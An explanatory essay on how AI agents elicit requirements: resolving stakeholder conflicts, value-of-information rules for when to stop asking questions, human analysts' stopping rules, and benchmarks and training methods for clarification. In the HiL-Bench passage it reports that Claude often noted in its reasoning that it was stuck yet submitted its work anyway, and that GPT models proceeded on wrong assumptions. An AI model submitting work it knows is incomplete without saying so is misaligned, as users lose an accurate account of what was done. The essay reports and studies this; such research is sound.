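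The other figures are less informative about negotiation. "Meaning preserved" compares the final requirements with the agents' first drafts, so it can't show whether either matched what a client wanted. The coverage of standards comes mainly from a later step, absent from the other two systems, that looks up the relevant clauses. When two people rated a sample of 74 requirements, QUARE scored highest for how easy they were to verify (4.27 out of 5, against 4.00 and 4.05), but its lead was much smaller than in a model judge's ratings.

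No real stakeholders took part, so the usual doubts about simulated stakeholders apply. The agents here also stand for qualities rather than people, so none of them has anything to lose by conceding. A real safety officer, who might be held responsible for a crash, could be much harder to satisfy. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a related problem.

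### One conflict in three specifications

Suppose Ruth and Owen own a bakery and ask an agent to build a website for ordering cakes. Ruth, who runs the shop, wants customers to get a full refund if they cancel at least 24 hours before collection, because their plans often change. Owen, who bakes, wants a limit of 72 hours, because by then he has bought the ingredients. Ruth owns 60% of the business and Owen 40%.

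| Method | What goes in the specification |
|---|---|
| Compromise | Customers get a full refund up to 72 hours before collection. From then until 24 hours before, they get a refund minus the cost of ingredients. |
| Vote, weighted by ownership | Customers get a full refund up to 24 hours before collection. |
| Recorded disagreement | Refund deadline not agreed. Ruth wants 24 hours because plans change; Owen wants 72 because he has bought the ingredients. The deadline must be a setting that the owners can change. Until they agree, customers phone the shop to cancel. |

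The agent could propose this compromise only because it had the owners' reasons as well as the two numbers. With the numbers alone, it might have split the difference at 48 hours, which would still have left Owen with unwanted ingredients and Ruth with unhappy customers.

The vote produces a clear requirement that is easy to test, but it leaves no record of Owen's objection. It also works only if the owners accept a rule beforehand, since they would tie with one vote each.

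Recording the disagreement leaves the decision with the owners and does little harm here, because a deadline is easy to change later. This approach would work badly for a choice that shapes the whole design, such as whether customers need accounts. The agent also has to specify what happens in the meantime, and even a temporary rule can favor one side. Having customers phone the shop is a reasonable temporary rule if they already do that.

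The agent could also write that customers may cancel "within a fair and reasonable time". Both owners would probably approve this, but whoever builds the website still has to pick a number, and one of the owners may not find out what it is until a customer asks for a refund.

### Whether a joint text hides the minority

A system that aims for broad approval may produce wording like this, or leave out whatever the smaller side cares about most. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could lead to short, bland statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's more basic objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never argued that deliberation should aim at consensus.

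The 2024 experiments give some evidence against the worry about minorities. The researchers placed each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated the weight w that the minority's opinions had in the group statement:

position of statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, but the critiques raised it to 0.36, giving minorities a disproportionately large influence on the text.

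Opinions moved the other way, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The statements might have caused this shift, since an agent's draft can influence what a reader wants. But people in groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't move further towards the majority, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

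The weight is also limited because it shows where a statement falls between two sides, but not whether it includes the minority's particular demand or reason. A vague statement might land in the middle too. Outside judges compared statements from the machine and from human mediators, and found no clear difference in whether the two sets of statements included the minority view.

Ordinary language models may represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine does. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising 3,000 public opinions and, using 4,500 human ratings, found that they systematically underrepresented minority views. An agent that interviews ten stakeholders and summarises the results in one go is closer to these models than to the Habermas Machine, which uses votes and critiques.

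Chooi and colleagues make the strongest objection, which is that the Habermas Machine protected minorities only on average. Its voting rule lets three people who slightly prefer a statement overrule two who can't stand it. They propose a guarantee instead, based on an idea called the proportional veto core. A group of voters can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives:

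share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − group's share of the voters

Two people in a group of five are 40% of the voters, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it.

For the bakery, suppose the agent proposes deadlines of 24, 36, 48, 60 and 72 hours and gives each owner equal weight. Each owner is half of the voters, so each can block any deadline that they rank below more than half of the options. Owen blocks 24 and 36, Ruth blocks 60 and 72, and only 48 remains. But if the agent had proposed 24, 26, 28, 30 and 72 hours, the same rule would have left 28, which is nearly what Ruth wanted. The fairness of the guarantee therefore depends on which options the agent proposes. The Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for making its candidates diverse, and Chooi and colleagues tested their method only on preferences that ChatGPT generated.

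A joint document can record disagreement. Tessler and colleagues (2026) count "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a valid result, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a prompt could tell the Habermas Machine to highlight disagreement. However, naming the dissenters may discourage honesty. Participants in the 2024 experiments wrote in private, which spared them social pressure, but everyone at the bakery will know who wanted 72 hours.

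People may also exaggerate. If critiques move the text towards whoever objects, a stakeholder who understands this has a reason to object to everything. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes sincerity. Exaggerating is harder when the agent asks for reasons that someone can check. Owen can show the agent his receipts for ingredients, and the agent can include their cost beside his objection even if Ruth wins the vote.

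## Deciding when to stop asking

At some point the agent has to stop asking Ruth and Owen for reasons and build their website. It should stop when the next answer is unlikely to improve the site enough to be worth the owners' trouble. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this in the 1960s and called the result the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the calculation to AI agents.

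### What an answer is worth

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on a delayed product but doesn't say who will read it. From the request, the agent puts the chance that it is for the board at 70% and the chance that it is for the engineers at 30%. The right version is worth 10 to the manager and the wrong one 2. If the agent starts writing now, its two options have these expected values:

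write for the board: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

write for the engineers: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

Dong and colleagues write b for the agent's current beliefs and V(b) for the expected value of the best action under those beliefs, here 7.6. The value of a question q is how much the agent expects V to rise once it has the answer:

VoI(q) = expected V after the answer − V(b)

If the manager is sure to answer correctly, the agent will always write the right version, so the question is worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4. The agent asks only if this exceeds the loss from asking. It would ask if interrupting the manager caused a loss of 1, but not if the manager were on a long flight and the delay caused a loss of 3.

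The manager may be wrong about who is coming to the meeting. If the manager's answer is right only 80% of the time, an agent that follows it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The question is then worth 0.8, which no longer makes up for the 1 lost by asking. At 70% accuracy or below, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would do at least as well by ignoring the answer and writing for the board. An open question to someone who hasn't formed a view yet is worthless for the same reason, even if the choice matters a lot.

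Unlike OPEN's information gain, the calculation also accounts for how much the choice of version matters. A reliable answer about the reader removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty whatever the two versions are worth. But if the wrong version were worth 9 instead of 2, the value of the question would fall from 2.4 to 0.3, and the agent should probably just start writing. The agent can also look for the answer elsewhere. If it can open the calendar invitation and see who is attending, it learns much the same thing with almost no effort.

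### How a language model supplies the numbers

In the example, the probabilities were given. Dong and colleagues get them from a language model.

1. The model lists how likely each possible intent is, given the conversation so far.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the current beliefs gives the chance of each answer.
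4. For each possible answer, the model reads the conversation with that answer added and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The agent calculates the value of each question and subtracts the cost. It asks the best one if the result is positive. Otherwise it stops and takes the best action.

Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold for each task. Someone still has to assign a value to each outcome and a penalty to each question, in the same units. In their experiments, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, and each question carried a fixed penalty, such as 0.05. Few clients could say how many questions a better website is worth to them, and the tenth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

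Restricting the questions to fixed answers keeps the calculation manageable, but in the study of OPEN, GPT-4 learned far more from open questions than from either-or questions.

### Results in four domains

Dong and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of task. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. In the second, it chose among 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, it saw five of a traveller's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights they would prefer. The fourth was set in an online shop, and the researchers had cut details from the request, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

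The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop, or keep asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold. The table shows GPT-4.1's score after subtracting 0.05 per question. For the fixed-number and threshold methods, it shows the best of several settings. The first column combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, so that the games together and the diagnosis each count for up to 10 points.

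| | Animals and diagnoses | Flights | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Model decides | 2.89 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed number | 8.30 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 7.84 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Value of information | 9.07 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Value of information scored highest in the first two columns, without trying several settings and keeping the best one. In the shop, asking nothing scored slightly higher than any method of asking. Value of information can also fall behind when the penalty for asking is small. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, asking as many questions as the rules allowed scored 14.40 on animals and diagnoses, while value of information scored 14.14.

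It also did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, it beat the best alternative at penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, by up to 1.36 points. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't lose points, on average, if it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty, so the model was probably overestimating what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, which is worrying because a mistaken diagnosis matters more.

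Two cases show the method at its best. After nine questions about a patient's abdominal pain, the agent was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped there. This agent continued because the value of another question was still 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, and by the thirteenth question it had switched to constipation. In an animal game with the same penalty, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. An agent with the 90% threshold would have kept asking until the seventeenth question.

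### Questions that only help together

The method evaluates each question as if it were the last, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. Suppose the agent could add sales forecasts to a report that is worth 7 without them. With the forecasts, the report is worth 10 if every reader is allowed to see them and they are final, but 2 if either condition fails. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding.

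With no answers, adding the forecasts is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, so the agent leaves them out. If it learns that every reader is allowed to see them, adding them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is still less than 7. Neither answer alone would change what the agent does, so each question has a value of zero and the agent asks neither. With both answers, it would add the forecasts in the one case out of four where both conditions hold:

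0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75

The pair of questions is therefore worth 0.75. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent should ask one and then ask the other only if the answer is yes, for an average penalty of 0.3.

An agent can avoid the mistake by looking further ahead, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With five yes-or-no questions to choose from, it must evaluate 10 combinations of question and answer to look one step ahead, 100 for two steps and 1,000 for three. Some researchers instead train a model to favor questions that are useful later. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) rewards a question partly for what it reveals immediately and partly for whether the model can guess the answer within three turns. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds an estimate of what each question makes possible later and subtracts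 a penalty for long conversations.

Roboticists had faced the same problem before language models. *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) describes a virtual robot that had to learn which of three balls to move and where to put it. Its teacher could only press the spacebar to approve of its actions. The robot planned its actions over time to reduce its uncertainty. It allowed a 0.5% chance in every half-second that the teacher would press the key by accident, so a single press wasn't enough to establish what the task was. When it had worked out the task, it moved the ball into place and displayed "Final". An agent would be sensible to treat a client's hurried "yes" as inconclusive too.

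### Fixed limits, confidence and stable drafts

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit on the number of questions, as in Spec Kit. Users know what to expect, and the agent can't wear them out with questions. But the right number depends on the task and the penalty for asking. For GPT-4.1, the best fixed number on the animal and diagnosis tasks was 20 at a penalty of 0.01 and 10 at a penalty of 0.05, while on the flight task it was never more than 4. A limit works better as a safeguard alongside another rule.

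A confidence threshold adapts to the conversation but doesn't account for how much a wrong guess would matter. With a threshold of 90%, the agent writing the report would ask who the reader is whenever it was less than 90% sure, even if the two versions differed by one sentence. Confidence can also refer either to the agent's ability to do the task or to its understanding of what the user wants. An agent may be sure that it can write a good board report but unsure whether the user wants one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model estimate the two separately and reports that this improves its decisions about when to ask.

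Another rule is to stop when the draft stops changing. Modern Analyst's *How to Tell When the Requirements Are Done* compares this to microwaving popcorn. The analyst tracks the time since the last new requirement and stops when the gap gets long enough. The rule needs no probabilities or prices, and a client can easily follow it. But a draft also stops changing when the interviewer keeps asking about the wrong things. The models in ReqElicitGym that hardly ever uncovered a style requirement could have reached a stable specification with no colours in it. An agent should therefore check that its recent questions covered different subjects before it concludes that nothing is missing.

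### How human analysts decide they have enough

People rarely calculate the value of the next question. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, cite several studies in which people stopped gathering information too soon. They describe four rules that systems analysts might use instead of calculating this value, and later researchers added a fifth.

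In *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, Gerhart and Windsor (2017) looked at how often people use each stopping rule. They asked 124 students to search online for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, and to explain why they stopped.

| Rule | The person stops when | Television | Job | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list made beforehand has an answer | 54% | 50% | 6% |
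| Single criterion | The one thing they care about is settled | 24% | 17% | 6% |
| Magnitude threshold | They feel they have enough | 9% | 17% | 57% |
| Representational stability | Their picture of the problem no longer changes | 7% | 6% | 19% |
| Difference threshold | The latest information adds nothing new | 6% | 2% | 11% |

The students decided when to stop by using lists for familiar searches and a sense of having enough for the unfamiliar one. An earlier experiment with 115 students found much the same pattern. The percentages are rough because the three people who classified the explanations often disagreed at first. Shopping for a television is also very different from interviewing a client.

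AI interviewers use versions of the same rules. OntoAgent works through a tree of requirement types, which serves as its mental list. The agents in InteractWeb-Bench use a magnitude threshold and build when they have "sufficient information". If the students are typical, people use the vaguer threshold rule when they don't know a subject well enough to make a list, which is also when they are least able to judge what is missing.

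The rule an analyst uses to decide when to stop seems to matter. In *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, Pitts and Browne (2004) studied 54 practising analysts in a laboratory and found that some rules led to more requirements and more complete ones. More and less experienced analysts tended to use different rules. In the design Pitts and Browne set out in 1998, analysts questioned a user about an online grocery service until they thought they had enough. They then got a second chance to ask questions, with prompts to build scenarios, think of specific instances and look for counterarguments. An agent could easily run through similar prompts before ending an interview.

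### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent can use any of these rules only if it knows there is a question to ask. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know this, using 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Annotators took tasks that good models could already do and put three to five gaps in each. A fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and two statements conflict in 22%. For example, an agent might have to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told how short a quick stop is.

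An agent can ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. If it asks about one of the gaps, it gets the missing information. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The benchmark includes only tasks that models almost never pass by guessing.

Trinh and colleagues measure precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

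Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The table gives results for database queries, then for software. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
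|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |

Every model did far worse when it had to notice the gaps itself. As in SWE-Clar, whole-task scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent that resolved each gap 61% of the time would resolve all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time. But even the model with the best recall left more than a third of the gaps unfilled. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

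The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini found more gaps by asking broad questions about databases, but wasted more of the colleague's time. Claude often noticed that something was missing. In 45% of the runs where it failed to follow the task's requirements, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

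An agent can see many of the gaps only after it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database requests without access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that has to ask all its questions before it opens a file will therefore miss many gaps, however well it calculates what each question is worth.

HiL-Bench includes only incomplete tasks, so it can't test whether an agent would avoid asking questions when nothing is missing. Telling an agent to ask questions also doesn't teach it when it has asked enough. The agents in SWE-Clar had such instructions and still stopped asking too soon.

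*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, uses problems in which a known set of facts determines the answer, so there is an exact point at which the model should stop asking. In the paper's example, a patient has arm pain. The model should stop once it learns that the pain is in the hand, the fingers don't change colour in the cold, and one finger clicks when it bends, because these answers point to trigger finger. A request for a website has no such point, so an agent needs to estimate how much the next answer would help.

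### How the value of an answer changes during the work

An answer can also lose its value while the agent works. Gulati and colleagues, who supplied missing information at set points in an agent's run, express this as an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. If three quarters of the agent's work on the report already assumes that the board will read it, an answer that was worth 2.4 at the start is now worth at most 0.6. C rises quickly when the missing information is about the goal, which affects nearly everything that follows, and more slowly when it is about which data to use, which affects fewer steps.

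The sharp drop in the value of late information about goals came from one set of short tasks. When agents repaired real software, learning the goal after 90% of the run still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. According to the paper's abstract, asking past the halfway point is worse than never asking, but in its detailed results late answers mostly helped a little or made no clear difference. The more reliable effect of waiting is wasted work. On a set of simulated office tasks, the share of actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0% when the answer came early to 22% when it came near the end.

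Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions without being told to, in 100 sessions per model on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. That is late to find out what the task is, but reasonable for clarifying a detail that comes up during the work. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 and finished more of the tasks (11% against 3%), but the two models differ in too many other ways to conclude that asking fewer questions is better.

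HiL-Bench and these experiments seem to conflict, since agents find gaps by working but late answers are less useful. An agent can account for both findings by asking about the purpose of the work immediately, looking through the files before it builds anything, and asking about details as soon as they come up.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to sit beside a customer service agent and decide, after each of the agent's actions, whether to ask the customer something. During training, the researchers know the customer's true goal, so they can measure how much each exchange helps:

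reward = log-probability of the true goal after the answer − log-probability before the question

Both terms are averages per word fragment, so that long goals don't count for more. A question that makes the true goal easier to predict earns a positive reward, a distracting one earns a negative reward, and not asking earns zero. The model therefore learns to ask only when a question is likely to help. Deng and colleagues used a strict simulated customer, who gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the customer had shared details more freely, the model could have earned rewards by asking something generic every time.

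The trained model was tested with five different agents on shop and airline requests. The agents completed 23.6% of tasks without questions and 27.3% when the model asked questions, an average of 1.2 per task. When an untrained model more than four times the size asked the questions, it averaged 2.6 per task and the agents completed 23.0%. Rewarding the model instead for questions that another model judged to be good matched the new reward on shop requests, which the model had trained on. On airline requests, the success rate was 8%, compared with 17.3% under the new reward.

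The gains are modest, partly because missing information wasn't the main obstacle. One of the five agents completed 15.4% of tasks with the vague request, 17.8% with the trained model's questions and 18.0% when it had the full request from the start. As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell.

Like OPEN's calculation, this reward doesn't account for how much an answer matters, so learning which wrapping paper a customer wants could earn as much as learning which order to cancel. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* assigns a value to each detail a tool needs and subtracts a penalty for repeated questions on the same point. The methods it was compared with asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions as its agent, yet covered less of what ambiguous tasks required.

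Trinh and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench tasks with a simpler reward. Each question about a real gap added 0.3, each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1, and a bonus at the end depended on the share of gaps found. Ignoring the bonus, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75). Choosing those two numbers means deciding how much of a person's time to spend on finding a missing requirement. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped it with software tasks, and vice versa.

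### What developers tell their models

Developers' written guidance addresses the same trade-off. In the first version of its Model Spec, a 2024 guide to how its models should behave, OpenAI told the models to ask instead of guessing when a request in a live conversation was markedly unclear. By default, they were not to ask if a program would receive the reply. Nobody would be there to answer, so asking would have a drawback and no benefit.

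Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It encourages Claude to find a way to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse, and to take special care before doing anything destructive. This fits the calculation, since a question is worth little when the manager can turn a board report into an engineers' report with one more request, and much more when the agent is about to email the report to the whole company.

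Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code use found that, on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Experienced users approved fewer of its actions individually but interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, by contrast, users interrupted or objected far more often than Claude Code asked, though their objections include complaints about finished work.

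An agent can ask fewer questions if the user is watching and steps in when it goes wrong. This works only for mistakes the user can see, such as a report in the wrong style. Nobody will notice a duplicate charge until the customer's bank statement arrives, so an agent should save its questions for choices that could lead to hidden mistakes like that.
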